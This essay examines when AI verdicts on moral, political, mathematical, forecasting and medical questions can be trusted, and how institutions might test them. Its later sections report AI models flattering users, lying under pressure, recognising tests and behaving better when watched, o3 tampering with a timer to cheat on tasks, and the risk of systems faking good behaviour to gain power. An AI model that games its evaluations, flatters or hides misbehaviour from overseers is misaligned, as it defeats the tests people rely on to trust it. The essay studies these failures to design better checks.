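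Hills explains the oddity through moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. These abilities usually take practice, and nobody can acquire them just by being told an answer. If the woman obeys the chatbot, she may do the right thing without grasping why it is right, and she will be no better prepared when her father refuses his medicine next month. Howell explains the oddity through character, because a borrowed moral belief may come without the feelings and motives that usually accompany it. Hills objects that these can develop later, and that beliefs people form by intuition can be just as isolated from them.

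Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that there is nothing to explain. In one of her cases, a man phones a friend to ask whether to save a drowning child even though it would ruin his suit. This is disturbing because he needs to ask, and taking the advice is the best thing he does. She contrasts him with an engaged couple who ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents for more wedding money. Unlike their friend, the couple have an interest in the answer. People also differ in how well they recognise unfairness, just as doctors differ in how well they read X-rays.

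David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so they are sometimes morally required to defer to a better judge. He traces the remaining unease to emotion. A good daughter responds to her father's fear and loneliness, while someone who defers may care only about doing whatever turns out to be right. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects the leading explanations of the unease, including those based on understanding and virtue, but still defends a moderate pessimism.

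The arguments about understanding and virtue seem strongest when people are deciding how to live, and weakest when the decision affects somebody else. A claimant who loses her benefit because of an examiner's prejudice gains nothing from his having reached his view unaided. Sliwa's and Enoch's arguments, though, depend on the adviser being a better judge. The couple have known their friend for years, but the woman has little evidence about the chatbot's moral judgement. She also can't assume that its advice is disinterested, because its developer may profit from answers that please her.

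### Artificial moral advisers

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a moral adviser that would avoid foundational deference. Users would supply their own moral principles, and the software would apply them with more information and greater consistency than people usually manage. This works best for someone whose principles are clear. The woman with the ill father knows her principles but not how much weight to give each one. The software would have to either ask her, which leaves her question unanswered, or choose the weights itself, which would mean setting the kind of priority Moor wanted people to set.

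Robert Sparrow rejects the whole idea in *Why machines cannot be moral*. He argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. A neighbour who nursed his own father can tell the woman that she has done enough, and this will mean something to her because of what he went through. Sparrow concludes that machines could offer only a shallow imitation of ethics. He is persuasive about consolation and example but less so about arguments, because a good reason to respect a confused man's wishes is still a good reason when it comes from a machine.

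In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce distinguish being an authority on moral questions from being skilled at acting well. They find no convincing reason to reduce moral expertise to either one. A machine might conceivably become an authority on moral questions without having any skill at acting well.

Another objection comes from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom, the capacity to judge particular situations well, by exercising it. A manager who lets software choose whom to hire does less judging and may become worse at it, even if the software is fairer than she was. Applicants whom she would have treated unfairly could reply that they care more about a fair decision than about her moral development. She could exercise her own judgement as far as possible while heeding the AI's recommendations, but she would still have to decide what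 to do when the two conflict. Yang, in *Against Moral Deference*, suggests treating conflicts as chances to learn and leaving the final say with the person, because the machine can't bear responsibility. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, also take deskilling seriously, and ask when advice from such machines would improve people instead. The Polish colonoscopy study makes the danger more plausible, but its researchers could measure skill by counting adenomas, and there is no equivalent measure for moral judgement.

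Some people would defer widely to AI rather than just take its advice, a position that Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* rejects. As the essay presents it, the case for deference is that people neglect suffering on a large scale, have intuitions that evolved for small tribes, fail to coordinate, and often act against their own preferences, so a system that did better might seem to deserve obedience. The essay replies that choosing, and sometimes choosing badly, is part of a good life, and that the case for deference contradicts itself. If people know so little about what is good that they should hand the question to an AI, they also can't be confident that the AI should maximise expected value. They couldn't rely on their later satisfaction as evidence that deferring was right either, since the AI might have shaped the preferences it claims to satisfy.

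### How people respond to moral advice from AI

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. They had the model answer 50 dilemmas from the column and asked Americans to rate both sets of advice. On average, participants found the model's answers slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

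Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants for *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. Participants were more averse to moral advice from an AI than from a person. They especially disliked utilitarian advice, such as a recommendation to sacrifice one person to save several, whether it came from an AI or a person. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than with a human adviser.

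These results are compatible because participants in Dillion's study rated pieces of advice, while those in Myers and Everett's judged advisers. Someone can distrust machines on moral questions and still like what a machine wrote.

An earlier experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested whether a chatbot's moral advice changes people's minds. ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes against. Each of 767 Americans read one of its answers and then judged a dilemma of this kind. Their judgements shifted towards whichever advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, but 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. People can therefore defer to a chatbot on a moral question and sincerely report that they made up their own minds.

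None of this shows whether the advice was right, because the people who rated an answer as "correct" had no answer key either. Researchers can still test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to realistic dilemmas with those of human participants. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of them were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. If a chatbot tells the woman that she should not move her father and also that she should not leave him at home, at least one answer is bad advice, whichever ethical view is right. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Newer models may do better,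 but the same method would work on them.

### What a moral verdict could be accurate about

Whether an AI could get a moral question right depends on what, if anything, makes moral claims true, which is a question studied in metaethics, a branch of philosophy. Moral realists hold that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on the people they bind, for example on the rules those people would accept after fair and informed discussion. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements mainly express attitudes, such as approval, and do not describe facts.

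| View | What an AI's moral verdict could be accurate about | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Moral facts that hold whatever people believe | Only indirectly, through arguments and other moral judgements they already trust |
| Constructivism | What the people concerned would accept under suitable conditions | Partly, by holding such a discussion and comparing the result |
| Non-cognitivism | No moral facts, but still the relevant facts, the consistency of a set of attitudes, and what the user would approve of on reflection | By checking the facts and the logic, and by asking the user |

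Moral realism gives people the most reason to defer to a better judge, but it also leaves them least able to recognise one. Sarah McGrath turned this into a challenge to realism in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there are deep moral facts that are hard to see, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. Most people do find it stranger, and the realist has to explain why.

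Cory Davia and Michele Palmira argue in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* that moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to know than oneself. If they are right, the suspicion should fade once an AI has been shown to be a much better moral judge than the people deferring to it. But this would first have to be shown to people who disagree about the answers to moral questions.

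Under constructivism, an AI's verdict can be a prediction about people. The chatbot could predict what rule patients, families and nurses would agree on for moving someone with dementia, and researchers could test the prediction by bringing such people together. But if people's actual agreement makes the rule binding, even an excellent prediction has no authority until they agree.

Non-cognitivists can easily explain why moral deference seems odd. *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* sets out the argument that beliefs should respond to good testimony, so if moral judgements should not, perhaps they aren't beliefs. Sliwa answers that simple versions of non-cognitivism can't make sense of moral disagreement, while more sophisticated ones leave room for deference. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, for example, allows that another person's acceptance of a norm can count in favour of accepting it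 oneself. A non-cognitivist could therefore give some weight to a wise adviser, though it is unclear whether software can accept a norm in the relevant sense.

Governments have to write trust norms before philosophers settle this question, but they can prefer uses of AI that make sense on all three views. For example, an AI that finds a factual error or a contradiction in someone's moral argument is useful whether or not there are moral facts.

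### Carrying methods over from questions with answers

Finnveden suggests finding methods of reasoning that work on questions with known answers and then applying them to questions without known answers. His example comes from Tom Davidson, who proposed training AI systems to recognise arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true. Researchers could develop such a system on factual questions, where they know which conclusions are false. If it learned to flag rhetorical tricks there, it might flag the same tricks in an argument about abortion.

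Howell makes a similar point about human experts. A common objection to moral expertise is that people could confirm an expert's record only if they already knew the moral truth, and then they wouldn't need the expert. He replies that someone who judges well about one range of values can check the expert's record there, then defer to the expert on questions outside it.

The inference works if whatever made the method succeed on the checkable questions also guides its answers to the others. Suppose half of the available AI methods follow the evidence on every question. The other half follow it only where their trainers could check the answers, and elsewhere give whatever answers readers find satisfying. Both kinds get 95% of the checkable questions right. If someone picks a method at random and it scores 95%, the chance that it follows the evidence on ethics is still 50%. Testing it on a thousand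 more questions of the same type would not change that chance.

Training could easily produce methods of the second kind. Forethought points out that people are poor at telling in the moment whether an explanation has clarified an idea or merely satisfied them. A developer who rewards answers that people find helpful may therefore get answers that grow more persuasive but no more accurate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what matters once people optimise for it. Forethought considers automated research on conceptual questions the most worrying case, because errors there could be large and invisible. For instance, people might come to treat digital minds as conscious when they are not, or deny moral standing to some that are conscious.

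A better test would use questions with answers that the trainers did not know during training, such as forecasts. A method that had learned only to produce answers its trainers liked should do worse on these. Finnveden favours testing on questions held back from training and wants developers to sort training text by date so that models could practise predicting events they had not read about.

One could even try this on ethics, by giving a method only texts written before 1750 and seeing whether it concludes that slavery is wrong. But such a test uses today's moral consensus as its answer key, so it can't distinguish a method that finds moral truths from one that predicts how opinion will change. It would also penalise a method that was right about something people still get wrong. Cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as Howell's example of torturing people for fun, can rule out a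 terrible method, but they are so easy that passing them doesn't show a method is good.

The transfer could also fail because ethics lacks the feedback that forecasting has. Forecasters improve by checking their predictions against events, and there is no comparable way to check a theory of justice. If non-cognitivists are right, there are no moral facts to find, however good someone is at finding facts. The transfer is therefore most plausible for the parts of moral reasoning that resemble factual reasoning, such as spotting a misleading statistic or a double standard, and much less plausible for choosing k.

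### Being right and having the right to decide

Being able to choose k correctly would not entitle an AI to impose it. Moor distinguished the power to make decisions from the ability to make them. Many Americans may be able to make a president's decisions well, but only the person who won the election has the authority to make them.

David Estlund developed the point in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He considers the argument that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better which these are, and that those people should therefore rule. He accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion, because being an expert does not make someone the boss. On his view, power over others needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably object to any proposed group of moral experts. They may suspect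 the experts of biases that no one has yet identified. Citizens who have read that chatbots favoured one presidential candidate could make the same objection to an AI.

John Danaher adapted this argument to software in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He feared that as governments relied more on algorithms, the people bound by their decisions would lose the chance to understand those decisions or take part in making them. Governments could limit the use of algorithms, or they could try to help people follow and influence what the algorithms do. Danaher doubted that either approach would succeed without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions.

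Some philosophers answer that political power is justified by its results. They would see little merit in a fair procedure that leaves thousands of disabled people without an income. But accuracy and legitimacy need not conflict if a government divides the decision. Britain's government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Most voters couldn't judge the bank's models, but they can vote out the ministers who chose the target. Similarly, a legislature could set k and let an agency use an AI to estimate p.

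The two parties' pact to let an AI settle their dispute about reassessing disability claimants is harder to justify. If they agree on their goals and disagree only about how reassessment affects employment and health, they have delegated a factual question. Asking the AI how much hardship is acceptable for each person who returns to work would also delegate the choice of values. A vote in parliament would give that delegation some legitimacy, but citizens on the losing side would need a realistic way to contest it and to reverse it later.

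### Adviser, critic, tie-breaker or decider

A trust norm for moral and political questions has to state what role an AI may play. As an adviser, the AI gives a view and the user decides. A norm could require the AI to separate its factual estimates from its value judgements and to show how its conclusion would change if the user weighed things differently. In the benefits case, the AI would report that the agency should grant the claim if k is 5 and deny it if k is 2. Krügel and colleagues' results suggest that an adviser has more influence than it appears to, because advice can sway people who believe they decided for themselves. Asking users for their own view first would at least let them compare it with their view after the advice.

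As a critic, the AI looks for faults in a position that someone already holds. Finnveden proposes tools that search a person's views for contradictions, or flag when she demands stronger evidence from her opponents than from her allies. He also suggests training AI systems to state each side's position so well that its supporters can't tell the AI's version from one of their own. People can check most of this work by rereading the two statements that supposedly conflict, or by asking supporters whether the summary of their view is fair. But an AI critic can still be partial. If it found contradictions mainly in conservatives' views, it would steer users without saying anything false.

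An AI that only breaks ties can still give one party an advantage. In 2018 Virginia settled a tied race for a seat in its legislature by drawing a name from a bowl. An AI's verdict might be better informed than a random draw, but the draw favours neither party. If a council ties on 40 votes over a decade, drawing lots will give each party about 20, while an AI that sides with one party 70% of the time will give it 28 and the other 12. The more evenly the council is split, the more often it will tie, and the more control the AI's bias will give that party. A norm could allow an AI to break ties on factual questions but leave ties about values to a chairperson whom the voters can remove.

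An AI could legitimately decide cases where people have already settled the values and others can test how well it applies them. Suppose a minister sets k at 4, which means granting every claim with more than a 20% chance of being valid, and the AI applies that threshold to physical claims within its tested domain. She can defend the number in parliament and change it if she thinks it lets through too many bad claims. Claimants who lose out from the change will know that she is responsible.

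## Tests an AI system should pass before its verdicts count

People can check an AI verdict directly, or they can infer its reliability from how the system did on other cases. A mathematician can read a proof line by line, whoever wrote it. The imaginary benefits agency has to rely on inference, because it wants the system so that examiners don't have to decide every claim from scratch. That inference is only as good as the agency's knowledge of whether earlier verdicts were right, and for some kinds of verdict the agency finds out late or never.

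| Kind of verdict | How people find out whether it was right | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks every step | The formal statement may differ from the claim people care about |
| Forecast | The event happens or it doesn't | Many forecasts take years to resolve, and many depend on the same few events |
| Diagnosis | Later tests or symptoms confirm or refute it | Somebody has to follow the patients, including those the system called healthy |
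| Policy judgement | Perhaps never | Nobody sees what the rejected policy would have done |

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof. A small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so a proof that passes is as good from an untrusted AI as from a professor.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, posted on 6 October 2026, announced a batch of results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the batch contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

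OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing a batch of 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Those 17 are about 2% of the batch, but the figure includes only the errors found by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he worries about the proofs that were not verified in Lean, which are more than half.

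Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help anyone deciding how far to trust the model's next unverified proof, because a list of successes doesn't show where it tends to go wrong.

Even when a proof passes Lean, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and check the written proof separately. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had done the first check for these results by 10 October. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why the second is needed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct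 factors instead, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only that the "translation" had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One lemma in the paper states a bound using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. They also argue that no algorithm could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That result covers all possible texts, so a mathematician can still compare one lemma with its Lean counterpart. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times'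 *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

A trust norm for mathematics could let people rely on a theorem once experts have confirmed its formal statement and Lean has accepted the proof. Everything else in the manuscript would need ordinary peer review. A result that outsiders can't inspect would not count yet. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct.

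Where there is no formal proof, experts must read the argument, and they have time to read only a limited number. First Proof is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. The best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems in the second batch right, according to Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). Even seven correct out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

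### Forecasts that events will settle

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating one's confidence makes the expected score worse, so forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

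A language model's forecasts are hard to grade because the answers may be in its training data. If that data runs to June, a question about an election in May tests the model's memory. Researchers can ask only about events after the training cutoff, but a model with a search tool may still find an article published after the event. Questions written in hindsight can also hint at their answers, since people seldom ask whether an obscure minister resigned unless something happened to him. The safest method is to collect the forecasts before anyone knows the answers and grade them once the answers are known.

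ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, works this way. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments (lower is better). It estimated from the trend that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range of late 2025 to early 2028. Much stronger models have come out since, so the gap may already have closed.

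A good score on such a test doesn't show that a system can make long-range forecasts. Test questions usually resolve within months, while a government may want to know what a pension reform will do in 20 years. A large number of questions can also mislead. If 150 out of 200 depend on whether one war ends, a system can score very well by guessing right about the war.

Before the trial's final results are in, the benefits agency could learn about its system by asking it how likely a tribunal is to overturn each denial and comparing these forecasts with the tribunal's decisions. But only some claimants appeal, so the agency would learn little about denials that weren't appealed.

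### How the MASAI trial fixed its standard in advance

Testing a diagnosis takes longer, and the Swedish MASAI trial is a good model. Its earlier results showed that AI-supported screening found more breast cancers with less work for radiologists. But the researchers had named interval cancers as the main measure. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. A system could improve its detection results by finding many harmless tumours, but that would not reduce interval cancers.

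*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a randomised trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, half to AI-supported screening and half to standard double reading. Randomisation made the two groups similar, so differences between patients couldn't easily explain the result. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

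MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which means it tested whether the new method was acceptably close to the old one or better. To pass, the trial had to show with 95% confidence that AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard screening, the margin the researchers had set.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
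| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported method passed because 1.18 is below 1.20, the limit set by the 20% margin. With a 15% margin, it would have failed on the same data. The researchers had to commit to a margin beforehand because choosing it after seeing the results would have let them produce either verdict.

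AusDoc's headline overstates what the trial showed. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Per million women screened, the confidence interval runs from about 620 fewer interval cancers to about 320 more. The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031), but finding harmless tumours also raises sensitivity.

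The result gives a screening service good reason to adopt this method, provided it uses the same software and at least one radiologist reads every scan. It doesn't justify removing the radiologist, because the trial never tested the AI alone. It also doesn't show that fewer women will die, or that a rival product would do as well. Gommers and colleagues say that services may consider implementing AI-supported screening, and the evidence wouldn't support a much stronger recommendation.

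The benefits agency could copy the design by randomly assigning claims to examiners with or without the system and declaring beforehand that wrongful denials must not rise by more than 10%. It would also have to decide in advance how long to wait, since MASAI took almost five years from the first screening to the final publication, and developers release new models much faster than that.

### How many clean cases it takes to rule out a rare error

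An average can hide a rare mistake that does great harm. Suppose the agency's system occasionally mistakes one person for another with the same name and denies a claim because of the wrong file. The agency wants to know that this happens in fewer than one claim in 1,000, which could still mean up to 100 claims a year.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when p is small. A run of 300 cases without an error therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and considerably more if one occurs.

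| Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Cases needed to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

A test that requires 3,000 clean cases will also reject many good systems. If a system's true error rate is one in 2,000, twice as good as the standard, it has only a 22% chance of getting through without an error. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74%. An agency that wants to pass good systems reliably needs a larger sample and a rule that tolerates a few errors, and it must choose that rule before counting them.

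The cases must also be independent. If 3,000 files come from 100 clinics, and the system misreads names only on certain clinics' forms, the agency has in effect tested only 100 forms. Finding no errors in 100 forms puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 3%. Small groups cause a similar problem. If only 200 claims in the sample concern a rare illness, a perfect result shows only that the error rate for that illness is probably below 1.5%.

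Errors in the reference answers can also limit the test's accuracy. If the agency's panel wrongly judges one case in 100, a perfect system will appear to make about 30 errors in 3,000 cases. To measure very rare errors, the panel must recheck every apparent mistake. It should also recheck a sample of the cases where it agreed with the system, because both may have made the same error.

### Why updates and new populations weaken the record

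The 3/n calculation applies to one version of a system on one kind of case. A developer can update the system without the agency noticing, and the update may fix old errors and introduce new ones. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later said that the update had done well in automated tests and a trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery.

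After each update, the agency can run the new version on the 3,000 cases that the panel has already judged, rather than start again. If the old and new versions disagree on 40 cases, any difference in their error counts comes from those 40, and the panel's answers show which version was right. This is quick and cheap. But if the vendor gets hold of the cases, or tunes each version until it passes, the set will gradually stop predicting how the system performs on new claims. The agency should therefore add recent claims and retire old ones.

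A new population can change what a verdict means even if the system works exactly as before. MASAI's figures imply that about eight women in 1,000 in the AI group had cancer. Screening flagged roughly six of them, along with about 15 women who had no cancer, so about 30% of the women it flagged were ill. In a younger population where cancer is half as common, screening with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about three women with cancer and still about 15 without, so only 18% of the women flagged would be ill. A doctor who still assumed 30% would greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged woman has cancer. Sensitivity may change too, since cancers are harder to see in the denser breast tissue common in younger women.

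The agency could receive claims unlike those in the trial after a recession, when more people with mild conditions apply. Its permission should therefore state the range of claims in the trial, and examiners should fall back on a weaker rule when incoming claims start to fall outside that range.

### Truthfulness, flattery and consistency

Testing a system's accuracy on the agency's own cases doesn't show whether it will give different people the same answer. General-purpose chatbots need separate tests of this consistency because many different people use them.

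In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, and people answered 94% truthfully. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they had become better at imitating what people write. The questions have been public for five years, so a high score today may partly reflect memorized answers.

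A model can also be wrong without being dishonest. Unlike TruthfulQA, the MASK benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in 2025 separates the two. They asked each model a question neutrally to establish its normal answer, then asked again under pressure, such as an instruction to promote a company, and counted a lie when the second answer contradicted the first. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. An institution that buys an AI adviser from a company with a stake in the advice should especially want this test.

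Tests for flattery change what the model is told about the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that AI assistants gave more favourable feedback on the same argument when users said they liked it, so the difference must have come from the users' stated opinion.

Like the consistency tests on moral dilemmas, these tests need no answer key. Suppose the agency submits 1,000 claim files twice, once with a note that the claimant's lawyer is asking and once with a note that the finance ministry is. If the verdict changes in 60 files, one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 60 of the 2,000 verdicts are mistaken. This is only a minimum, because the test misses claims that the system wrongly denies both times. On political questions, a tester could ask for the evidence on rent control while posing first as a tenant and then as a landlord. The answers may reasonably differ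 in tone, but they should describe the same effect on rents.

### How tests mislead

Some benchmarks contain wrong answers. MMLU, for years one of the most widely quoted tests of language models, consists of multiple-choice exam questions. Gema and colleagues (2024) checked a sample by hand and estimated that 6.5% of the questions contained an error. In the virology section, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. A system that knew every correct answer could therefore score only about 93% on such a test, and a score of 99% would probably mean that the system had learned the test's mistakes.

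A subtler problem is that a model may notice it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models test transcripts and real conversations and asked them to tell the two apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from one automated audit. When the company suppressed the internal signals associated with such suspicions, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

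Suppose a system recognises 90% of test cases and behaves unusually well on those. Out of 3,000 error-free cases, only 300 show how it ordinarily behaves, so the 3/n calculation gives an upper bound of 1% on its error rate instead of 0.1%. The agency can avoid most of the problem by running its trial on live claims, since these are ordinary work. It is harder for a developer to test whether a model would help to conceal a fraud, because the developer has to invent the fraud.

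Test scores also depend on how the testers count cheating. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When the task was to make a program run faster, for example, the model tampered with the timer. On another set of tasks it cheated in less than 1% of attempts. One likely reason for the difference is that the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. METR counted the cheating as failure, and noted that o3 would have outscored human experts on those tasks if the cheating had counted as success.

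Suppose a system makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are honest successes, 30 are cheats and 20 are failures. Its score is 50% if cheats count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 71% if the tester excludes them. Someone who wants honest work should use the 50%, but the 30% cheating rate matters just as much, because it predicts what the system will do when nobody inspects its method. A trust norm should require testers to report both the honest success rate and the cheating rate.

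The benefits system could rely on a less obvious shortcut. If old files carry the initials of the adjudicator who decided them, a model could learn which adjudicators are strict and match the panel without learning much about disability. It would then fail on new claims, which carry no initials. The agency would not catch this by testing on more of the vendor's old files.

### Judgements that nobody can check

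Some of the most valuable verdicts would answer questions that no later event settles. An AI company might ask whether its plan for building a more powerful model is safe, or a government might ask which of ten research programmes it should fund. The answer may depend on thousands of pages of evidence and on judgements about what matters, which nobody can score.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, considered in 2025 when a developer would be justified in handing its safety work to AI systems. He says the developer would have to show that the systems are at least as capable as the human experts they replace, that they aren't faking good behaviour during tests, and that they will stay as trustworthy until the job is finished. He doesn't require people to verify the systems' conclusions. If the systems meet all three conditions, letting them decide should be about as safe as letting the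 experts decide with much more time.

The same experts have to judge the tests, and they may reward arguments about safety that merely sound right to them. Clymer would therefore examine how the system changes its mind as well as what it concludes. A developer can give it new evidence and see whether it revises its views as the most reasonable people would. People can often recognise a sensible revision even when they don't know the final answer.

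Testers could use research that a laboratory has finished but not yet published to check whether an AI system revises its judgements sensibly as evidence arrives. They would give the system and a group of experts the plan of the study, ask both for a judgement, and then reveal the results in stages. A system would do badly if it ignored a result that counted against its judgement, or reversed its judgement over a trivial one. The test would cover only questions that a study can answer.

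Good behaviour on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee good judgement on new ones, even if the system isn't pretending. An honest and gifted surgeon may run a hospital's budget badly. Clymer suggests moving in small steps, so that a system trustworthy on three months' work helps to create and check one that can do six months' work, and so on. Seven doublings lead from three months to 32 years. If each step has an independent 5% chance of introducing a flaw that nobody notices, the chance of getting through all seven without one is about 70%. Clymer hopes that later systems will find and repair earlier flaws, which would improve the odds, but later systems could also make things worse.

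Ryan Greenblatt takes up the same problem in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He defines full deference as letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. He wants developers to start by ruling out the main ways tests could badly mislead them. A system might behave well only to gain power later, or behave differently because it has noticed the test. Someone might also have tampered with its training data, or might hijack it with malicious inputs after the tests.

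He would rely on tests of behaviour only after that. These have to measure whether the system is competent, including at confusing conceptual work, and whether it tries to do a good job on tasks where poor work would go unnoticed. Some tests must also show that the results carry over to work that people can't check. Developers could then use the tests to improve the system, while taking care not to train it merely to pass them.

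Greenblatt's target is a system that matches the best human experts in ability, judgement and effort, and continues to do so through a huge amount of work. He thinks matching them over any reasonable period, such as a month, is harder than extending that month to a decade. He also favours deferring to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, partly because people can oversee them more easily. He admits that nobody knows what level would be enough, and that his post doesn't make clear exactly what is needed.

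The plan depends heavily on its first step, which Greenblatt mostly assumes others have completed. The evidence that models recognise tests suggests this step isn't complete. He also assumes that ordinary changes in circumstances, without deception or tampering, are unlikely to make good tests badly misleading. The example of the surgeon with the hospital budget gives reason to doubt that, as does the model that cheated on one set of tasks but hardly ever on another.

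Deference can be partial, however. Greenblatt allows for deferring to AI on some tasks while people keep others, and an institution could defer on more tasks as the evidence supports it. The government with ten research programmes might let a system with a strong forecasting record predict how often each would produce a usable result, while its own experts judge which results matter.

Greenblatt describes an "indifference point" for full deference, where a developer's best guess is that deferring is better than the alternatives. He warns that the risk could still be extremely high at that point if time is running out. A rule written in advance would need to specify who may declare that time is running out, because a company that wants to go ahead can always claim that a rival is close behind.

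## How members of the public have deliberated on trusting AI

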